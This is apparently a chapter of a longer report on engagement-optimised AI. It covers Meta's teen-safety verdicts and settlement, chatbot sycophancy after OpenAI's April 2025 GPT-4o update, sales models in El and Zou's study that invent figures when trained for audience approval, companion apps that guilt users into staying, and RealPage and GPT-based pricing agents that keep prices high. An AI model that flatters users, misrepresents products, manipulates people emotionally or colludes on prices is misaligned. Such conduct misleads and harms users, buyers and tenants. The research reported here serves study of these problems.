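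Juries reached the first verdicts in March 2026, on consecutive days. In New Mexico a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for enabling child exploitation. The state had asked for $2 billion, according to Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026). In Los Angeles a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive products that had harmed one young user, and awarded $6 million in total. Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). In August a New Mexico judge added $567 million, and Meta said it would appeal that too.

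The states' own trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. On 26 August, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal for 29 of the states the same day. Texas made a separate agreement, which brings the total to about $18 billion. Florida and New Mexico did not join either agreement, and lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

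### Suing over design instead of posts

For decades, a US law known as Section 230 had stopped most cases like these. It protects websites from liability for what their users post, though the users themselves can still be liable. A parent who sued Instagram over a user's video about dieting would therefore usually lose.

The plaintiffs blamed infinite scroll (a page that never ends), autoplay, notifications and algorithmic recommendations, which they described as design defects separate from anything users had posted. The judge in the Los Angeles case agreed that these were "product design and other non-speech issues", and the New Mexico court reasoned in a similar way. The states also accused Meta of lying to the public about safety and of collecting data on children under 13. Section 230 gives a company little protection for its own statements and data collection.

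Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), argues that design cannot really be separated from content. He imagines an Instagram with the same scroll, autoplay and recommendations, on which every video shows paint drying. Nobody would be addicted to it, he reasons, so the harm must come from the content. But the example shows only that dull posts are enough to prevent the harm, not whether the features add to it when the posts are interesting. Testing that would require keeping the posts and removing the features.

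The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, raises an objection that is harder to answer. He argues that deciding how to present other people's posts is an editorial decision, so a claim about presentation is a claim about publishing. The objection is strongest for ranking, which consists of choosing posts, and much weaker for a notification sent at two in the morning. Ranking therefore has the best claim to legal protection, and it is also the feature that matters most to the argument about faithful AI.

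### What Meta knew, and what it disputes

Some of the internal evidence predates the leak. In 2019 Meta's researchers interviewed 24 people whose use of the product the company had flagged as problematic, a label it applied to an estimated 12.5% of users. Their report concluded that, according to the best outside research, Facebook had a negative effect on well-being. Tech Daily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits* reports that other documents describe efforts to increase the time teenagers spent on the apps, even during school or through secret second accounts.

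The 24 people interviewed were chosen because they had a problem, so the interviews can't show that Facebook caused it. They are better evidence about the company, which had estimated that one in eight users was having difficulty while parts of the company were still trying to increase the time teenagers spent on its platforms.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told the Oakland jury that Meta put profit before safety and designed its products around how often and how long people used them. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports his explanation that the company makes no money once people step away. A trial witness also described some of the safety tools as "designed to fail", according to AFP's *Some of Meta's safety tools were 'designed to fail'* (2026). The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets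 Harmful Product Design* reports internal data showing that under 2% of users had adopted some of the tools and that under 1% of young Americans on the platforms had parental supervision switched on. Low take-up doesn't prove bad faith, since parents may not have known or cared about the tools, but a company that tracks these figures knows when a tool isn't working.

Meta has called the states' claims "unsubstantiated", and it settled without admitting wrongdoing. It points to the Teen Accounts it introduced in 2024, which apply some protections automatically. ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied in court that he had hidden safety information from the public. Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* reports that lawyers also asked him about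 his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety. Meta settled the next day, so no jury ruled on the states' evidence.

If the documents are a fair sample, this case is close to the original Mark, because Meta wanted more of teenagers' time and built products that got it.

### What the settlement changes

The new rules cover users aged 13 to 17. Meta has to cap their combined use of Facebook and Instagram at two hours a day, interrupt them after 15, 60 and 90 minutes, and block both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift the cap or the night block. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must also hide the number of likes, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, silence notifications at night and in school hours, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports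 of harmful content within six hours. Within a year it must be able to tell children, teenagers and adults apart.

The duties on ranking are much lighter. Meta must offer teenagers a feed without personalisation and remind them of it four times a year. Europeans have had such a feed for years, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute knows of no measurable evidence that it made young people more satisfied or improved their well-being. Meta must also prompt teenagers with a clear option to turn off autoplay, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta*. It can keep infinite scroll. In Jackson (2026), *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University calls the optional feed "a major missed opportunity", because few users change their default settings. She would have let users choose which topics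 and people their recommendations draw on.

So the deal limits how much teenagers engage but leaves engagement as the target. Within the permitted two hours, Meta can still train its models to hold a 14-year-old's attention as firmly as possible, and better models will do this more effectively. In the illustrative model from the first section, the cap sets a maximum for x. This is a real strength, because cheaper or better AI cannot push x past that maximum as long as Meta recognises its teenage users. An expert interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) thinks a determined teenager could find a way round the rules.

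Meta owes fixed instalments over ten years, whatever its young users do. The payments give it a good reason to avoid another lawsuit but no direct reason to change how it ranks posts now. A charge on each unit of harm, by contrast, would make every extra hour of a teenager's time less profitable.

Meta pays about $5 billion of the total only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat accept equivalent terms. In that case the daily cap also falls to one hour, and the limits last ten years instead of five. Meta nevertheless urged TikTok and YouTube to join. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". Meta may value equal restrictions at more than $5 billion, or it may expect its rivals to refuse. The argument is sound either way, because a platform that limits itself alone loses users to those that don't. In *What's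 in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, agrees but asks why it took a court case for Meta to accept this.

### The price and the delay

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion. The table converts each sum into the time Meta needed to take in that much.

| Payment | Amount | Equivalent in Meta's 2025 revenue |
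|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict (total, shared with YouTube) | $6 million | 16 minutes |
| New Mexico, jury and judge together | $942 million | 41 hours |
| Settlement with 47 states, guaranteed part | $12.2 billion | 22 days |
| Settlement with 47 states, maximum | $17.1 billion | 31 days |

Spread over ten years, even the maximum settlement would cost Meta about 0.9% of one year's revenue annually, which is why Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026) describes it as a 1% tax. The total looks larger against earnings, at about three months' profit. Meta had warned in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely or impossible. The Los Angeles sum is small because the case concerned one person, and thousands of similar suits are pending.

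The delay is the more serious weakness. The settlement came nearly five years after the Journal's reports and seven years after the 2019 interviews. A girl who was 13 when the Journal published was 18 or nearly 18 when Meta signed, so she will get little or nothing from protections that end at 18. Meta then had four to six months to introduce most of them.

Platforms change their products much faster than these lawsuits proceed. X revised its ranking weights between August and December 2026. The lawsuits may have had some effect before they ended, since Teen Accounts appeared the year after the states sued. But such lawsuits depend on outsiders learning what happens inside the company, which here took an employee willing to copy documents and then years of legal demands for more. Jennifer King of Stanford University, also quoted by Bansal and Hendrix, expects AI developers to get less time.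 She says they are "not going to have 5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy".

### Europe's orders on addictive design

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, even if no user has been injured.

In February 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings against TikTok, objecting that infinite scroll keeps rewarding users with new content and can push them into "autopilot mode". According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion, according to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll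 breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). The maximum fine would be close to the guaranteed part of the American settlement, and the changes would affect features that the settlement leaves mostly unchanged.

Then on 6 November the EU told TikTok to change the For You feed itself because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). This complaint is about what the ranking selects, so it addresses the source of the problem more directly than a limit on hours. The companies could still challenge the two sets of findings from earlier in the year, so Europe's results so far fall short of its formal powers.

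### Speech, and the evidence of harm

Some critics object less to the settlement's aims than to how the states achieved them. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, calls it jawboning, in which officials press a company to restrict speech in ways the US Constitution forbids the government to impose directly. The deal obliges Meta to reduce teenagers' exposure to material on gambling and "risky stunts" and to hide like counts, although a federal appeals court had provisionally blocked a similar Californian rule on like counts. Age checks require information about every user, which threatens the anonymity of adults too. Only nine months before it settled, Meta (2025) had itself sued over California's limits on personalised feeds, arguing that they violate the First Amendment.

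The states' defenders answer that Meta agreed to all this voluntarily. Kosseff replies that a company facing a potentially ruinous judgment had little choice, and that Meta cannot give away its users' rights. A stronger defence is that, although every settlement follows a threat of losing in court, this threat rested partly on ordinary laws against deceiving customers and collecting children's data. Those laws justify the ban on false safety claims and make a fair case for limits on hours and notifications. They do little to justify the rules on stunts and gambling, which have no obvious connection to deception or compulsive use.

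Critics also doubt that the platforms cause the harm. Unhappy teenagers may scroll more because they are unhappy, and the large feed experiment by Stray and colleagues detected no effect of its alternative rankings on well-being. But an average effect near zero is compatible with serious harm to a minority of users, and the Los Angeles jury had to decide only what had happened to one young woman. The deception claims depend even less on the science, since they concern whether Meta's public statements matched what it knew.

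The settlement could produce better evidence, because millions of teenagers will face the same new limits at about the same time. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, but the states must keep the audit reports confidential, and the public will see only summaries.

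## Chatbots trained to please users and win customers

Chatbots write their own answers instead of selecting other people's posts as feeds do, but the companies behind both learn from users' reactions. Developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, a proxy with much the same weakness as engagement, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reversed the best-known case within days, far faster than Facebook responded to its own research. ChatGPT has since begun to carry advertising, which gives OpenAI more commercial reason to tolerate milder flattery.

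### How approval enters training

Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as a loop. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the highly rated kind more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Developers weight each signal, and their choice of weights shapes the model's behaviour, as it does in feed ranking.

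Suppose a user has just resigned to sell candles online and asks what the chatbot thinks. One possible answer congratulates him, and another asks how long his savings will last. In this invented example, the main reward signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the congratulations 0.6. Half of users would give the candid answer a thumbs-up, and 90% would give one to the congratulations. If the company adds approval to the main signal with a weight w, the totals are

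candid answer: 0.8 + 0.5w

congratulations: 0.6 + 0.9w

The candid answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.5. Above that, every round of training makes the model more likely to congratulate the user, though nobody at the company intended to build a model that flatters. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy describes sycophantic models as tailoring their responses to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of making the responses better.

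### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

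OpenAI had run its usual checks before the release. The model did well on standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk at length to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not report sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model because of the good results, despite a few testers' unease.

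OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

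This resembles the second version of Mark's story, in which he is dismayed by what his system does. The model did well on the thumbs-up signal, but OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. This account comes from OpenAI, and bad publicity gave the company another reason to act, but it did withdraw a version that its trial users had liked.

### What flattery does to users

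The April update was extreme, but milder flattery is normal. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had decided against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. When the models took a clear position on statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, they endorsed the conduct 47% of the time.

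Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effects of flattery by AI. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People who received endorsement rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the two experiments that used imagined conflicts. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the AI more, and their stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher. Flattery has an externality too, because some of the harm falls on people outside the conversation, such as the friend who doesn't get an apology.

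Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the disapproving AI making people more contrite than they would have been without advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot blamed the other party no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that party's point of view.

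They did find a slower harm. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The flattered group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as before, but felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The difference in satisfaction is small, but three weeks is a short time to look for one.

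Flattering advice can also be informative. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted an ordinary chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the chatbot brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with people who had no chatbot. It also made answers more accurate on questions with a correct solution. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people apart. A version prompted to flatter more moderated choices less, but it did not push people apart either.

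These findings probably differ because the conversations were about different subjects. A chatbot can give an investor information about shares that the investor had not considered, and this can outweigh its agreeable tone. In a quarrel, it gets only one side's account and has few facts to weigh against it. The evidence of harm is therefore strongest for personal advice.

### Models trained to win an audience

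OpenAI added the approval signal to make a more helpful product. Other companies will train models directly to sell things. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulates what might follow. The title refers to an essay by the writer Scott Alexander in which Moloch stands for competition that drives everyone towards an outcome nobody wants.

They had two small open models, Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama from Meta, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions for every task required accuracy. For example, the sales model had to encourage purchases "while staying true to the provided description".

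For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions of a message. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters who each chose between the versions, and El and Zou trained the model on the one the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each character had thought of the two versions. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the untrained ones on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

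The table gives the results for text feedback. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself. The other figures are percentages of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Task and measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | 50 | 50.5 | 50 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: contests won | 50 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.9 |
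| Elections: invented figures | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: contests won | 50 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.4 |
| Social media: invented figures | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons. The pattern was clearest in Qwen's social media posts, which had the largest gain in popularity and almost three times as many invented figures. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave 80. A sales pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material.

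Some of the increases are tiny in absolute terms. The abstract's 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's change from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. The abstract pairs it with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method. Qwen's misrepresentation increased although its sales barely did, so deception was not simply a by-product of selling more. The test for what the paper calls disinformation looked only for numbers missing from the source, so it would count careless errors as well as lies.

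El and Zou repeated all their experiments with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Populist language and misrepresentation rose again, by 19% and 18% on average relative to the untrained models. Invented figures in campaign statements did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The increases in populist language and misrepresentation are therefore the more dependable findings.

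The trained Llama was also more persuasive to real people, who preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices (56%), almost exactly the rate in simulation. The test did not establish whether false claims caused this preference.

### Amplification or a new fault

El and Zou's models were instructed to be accurate but were rewarded in training only for winning, and after training they broke their instructions more often. Pressure from the audience had created a fault that the operator did not request, rather than simply amplifying an existing aim. In this case, the argument's first premise, that developers can make AI that serves its operator, partly fails.

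The experiment tests selection by an audience. It includes no rival companies, since both versions of each message came from the same model, but competition gives a company a reason to train this way. A seller without competitors could train the same way but would have less need to.

The company's response then determines what kind of problem it has. Suppose a retailer discovers that its sales model has begun to invent materials. If it retrains the model, the episode was a failure of direct alignment, like the GPT-4o update. If it keeps the model because sales are up, deception has become company policy, and the AI is now doing what its operator wants. Better testing would help with the first problem, but correcting the second takes a regulator or a lawsuit. Competition makes keeping the model more tempting, because a retailer that retrains may lose customers to one that doesn't.

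Some AI developers restrict such training themselves. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, the company's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Advertising, companions and subscriptions

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a last resort. In January 2026 the company announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT, two days after Google had insisted that it had no current plans for them in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). Advertisements started in February for American adults on the free version and the $8-a-month plan. By the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

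OpenAI keeps advertisements separate from the system that writes ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how separate software turns the conversation into search queries, a language model selects suitable advertisements, and an auction decides which one appears below the reply and at what price. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that advertisements are not eligible to appear near topics such as health or politics. The company also reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", without giving figures.

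If the barrier holds, no advertiser can buy a favourable answer. But the barrier doesn't remove the incentive that shaped social media feeds, because each additional conversation is another chance to show an advertisement. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August and was earning less than a dollar a year per user from advertising. The price of a thousand views had already fallen from $60 to $25 within weeks, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026). At the lower price, it takes 2.4 times as many views to earn the same amount. OpenAI is also under pressure to justify a valuation of $852 billion before it sells shares to the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026). It plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, which could bring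 advertising closer to the conversation.

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, depend even more on users coming back. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined how six popular apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the responses used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned them in training.

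Subscriptions weaken the link between time and revenue, because a customer on a flat fee who chats for twice as long uses more computing but pays nothing extra. The company still needs the customer to renew, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments flattery made people more willing to return. Anthropic, which sells subscriptions and services to businesses, announced in February 2026 that its chatbot Claude would carry no advertising, partly because advertising would reward the company for keeping people talking. Without advertising, Anthropic has less reason to prolong conversations, but it still has a reason to please users. A company can also revise such a promise, as OpenAI's change of mind shows.

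### Whether users leave

Companies also lose customers if people stop trusting the product, which may limit flattery even without a regulator. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also sent their opening questions to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of user discussions, some people complained that ChatGPT's feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position, though others valued the support.

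This pressure seems to do more to keep flattery from increasing than to reduce it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more objective version and two more flattering ones. On a five-point scale, users rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect and 0.52 lower for trust. The ordinary chatbot scored about the same as the flattering ones. A company would gain little by adding flattery but lose approval by removing it. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

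Customers can push a company towards the more agreeable product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model in August 2025, many users protested at losing a companion they found warmer, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

Users have little reason to leave a flattering chatbot until they learn to distrust it, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "honest". The flattery in the April 2025 update was easy to notice because it was so excessive. It is not obvious when a chatbot sides with users in half of the quarrels where they were wrong, because each answer looks reasonable to the person who receives it.

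False sales claims are easier to catch. A buyer who receives a watch case that isn't silicone can return it and avoid the seller. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented claims, which their simulated audience could not do. A voter misled by a campaign statement has to wait years to vote again, and a friend who is owed an apology isn't the chatbot's customer, so has no subscription to cancel.

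## Rent-setting software and pricing algorithms

The risk of losing tenants to cheaper buildings normally keeps rents down, but it has less effect when competing buildings take their prices from the same software. RealPage, a Texas company, sold such software to many of the largest American landlords. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added several landlords to the case. Economists call the wider problem algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level, sometimes without anyone having planned it.

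### How the software recommended rents

RealPage's software gave landlords a suggested price for each available flat every day, as Newsday explains. According to the Justice Department, it calculated these prices partly from private information that competing landlords had shared with RealPage, such as the rents their tenants were paying. Landlords can ordinarily see the rents their rivals advertise, but not the rents their rivals' tenants agreed to. RealPage also collected this information through market surveys and hosted meetings where competing managers exchanged it.

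Landlords could reject the suggestions, but the government's complaint described several ways RealPage made this harder. Landlords could set the software to accept its recommendations automatically. Managers who wanted a different price had to give a reason, and RealPage's pricing advisers could take a disagreement to the manager's superior. Some features also limited how far the recommended rent could fall.

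### Two landlords and one tool

In a made-up example, two landlords, A and B, each own 100 similar flats in the same district and can charge $1,500 or $1,600 a month. Their running costs are the same at either rent.

| Rents | Flats A lets | A's monthly income | Flats B lets | B's monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1,500 | 95 | $142,500 | 95 | $142,500 |
| A charges $1,500, B charges $1,600 | 99 | $148,500 | 88 | $140,800 |
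| Both charge $1,600 | 92 | $147,200 | 92 | $147,200 |

Two landlords who set their rents separately end up charging $1,500. If both charge $1,600, either can gain $1,300 a month by cutting its rent and taking some of the other's tenants. Once both charge $1,500, neither gains by raising its rent alone.

Now suppose both follow a tool that recommends $1,600. Each earns $4,700 a month more than before, though they have never spoken to each other. A could still undercut B, but B's software would soon detect the empty flats and recommend a lower rent. If that took a month, A would gain $1,300 in that month and lose $4,700 in every later month. Tenants pay $100 more in 184 flats, and six more flats stand empty.

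Pricing software could instead look only for the best rent for A, given what B charges, and it would then recommend $1,500. Software like that might also help a landlord who had been charging too little because they didn't know the market. The dispute over RealPage was largely about which of these two ways its software worked.

### How much rents rose

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found signs of both. They matched records of which property managers had adopted pricing software with data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. When the market was strong, managers using the software raised rents faster than others and had more empty flats. In a slump, they cut rents further and filled more flats. Better information would produce this pattern.

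Calder-Wang and Kim then estimated how tenants choose between buildings, and tested whether the adopters' rents were closer to what landlords would charge if each maximised their own profit or if they maximised profit together. The rents fitted coordination better. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that it raised rents by about $25 a month per flat, across 4.2 million flats. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers, building on this work, estimated the increase at $70 a month for tenants in buildings that used the software, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023.

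RealPage objects that landlords accept fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases, and that its software often recommends lower rents and never tells landlords to keep flats off the market. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because a manager who sees a recommendation of $1,600 and charges $1,590 has rejected it and still raised the rent. But the $25 and $70 estimates both depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination, which nobody can observe, and the gap between them shows how much the assumptions matter.

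### The lawsuits and the new laws

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. Its software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train the software on such data if they are at least 12 months old, but the software may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts, stop its market surveys and accept a court-appointed monitor. The agreement lasts seven years, and the department can end it after four, according to the law firm Reed Smith. RealPage paid no damages and admitted nothing. In a July filing in the case against the landlord Willow Bridge, the Justice Department (2026) refers to the judgment as already entered.

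Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, quoted by Common Dreams, called the settlement a "sham" because "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The two-landlord example partly supports him. Rents rise there because both landlords follow a tool that aims to raise their joint income, and the tool could use advertised rents to do so. But old data covering a whole state make it much harder to tell when a rival across the street starts undercutting. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the department has told the court the deal fully resolves the problem.

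Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, soon after the news organisation ProPublica exposed the practice. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The companies deny wrongdoing. The settlements equal about five weeks of the overcharge on the White House estimate, or three and a half months on Calder-Wang and Kim's, though they cover seven years.

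Some cases continue. RealPage argues that its federal settlement makes the states' claims pointless, which the states disputed in September 2026 (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Several landlords have settled separately. A judge approved the federal deal with Greystar in March, and LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

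Cities and states have also changed the law. San Francisco banned this kind of rent-setting software in 2024, and Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Jersey City followed. New York's ban, the first statewide one, took effect in December 2025. California has a broader law, which has applied to all industries since January 2026. It forbids companies to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. Colorado's governor vetoed a ban in 2025. RealPage sued Berkeley and then New York over their bans, arguing that the First Amendment protects its recommendations as speech. Meta made a similar argument about personalised feeds.

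### Language models as pricing managers

RealPage's customers shared a supplier and sent it their data. Researchers have since tested whether prices also rise when each firm has its own pricing agent and the agents share nothing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for two simulated firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for the next round.

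The agents' instructions told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or price wars. The agents did not know that their rival was an AI. Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, was 1.47. A single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. One added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability", and the other reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. With the reminder, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the profitability instructions, prices were higher and total profit came close to the monopoly level. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits, which should make a quick price cut more attractive, left the average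 at 1.69. In February 2026 the newer GPT-5.2, given the profitability instructions, averaged 1.79.

The agents' notes suggest why. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers rewound runs to an earlier point and replaced the agent's notes with notes that warned against a price war. The agent then chose a significantly higher price.

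Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four firms in a similar market and varied the models running them, using the cheapest model from each of four developers. When Claude ran all four firms, they made 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. The figure was 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. When GPT ran all four, they made none of it, because they raised prices above even the monopoly level and drove customers away.

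Having competing firms use different models did not reliably lower prices. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets. Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek when they shared a market, because those two charged slightly less. A court looking for the firm that raised prices first would therefore find one that had gained relatively little.

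High prices in a simulation don't always result from a strategy. Some economists think older learning algorithms produced similar results because they experimented too little to find that a lower price would be more profitable. GPT's behaviour in Lee's test looks more like this kind of incompetence, which harms the operator as well as its customers. The simulated markets are also simple, but Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found a comparable pattern among German petrol stations. Where two stations were the only local competitors, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

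### Warnings, fines and a third seller

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the two-firm experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried three remedies. The first was a warning in the instructions that somebody was monitoring the market. The second was a penalty, subtracted from profits, that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents saw only the reduced profit and did not know the rule. The third was an extra seller that set random prices around the old competitive level.

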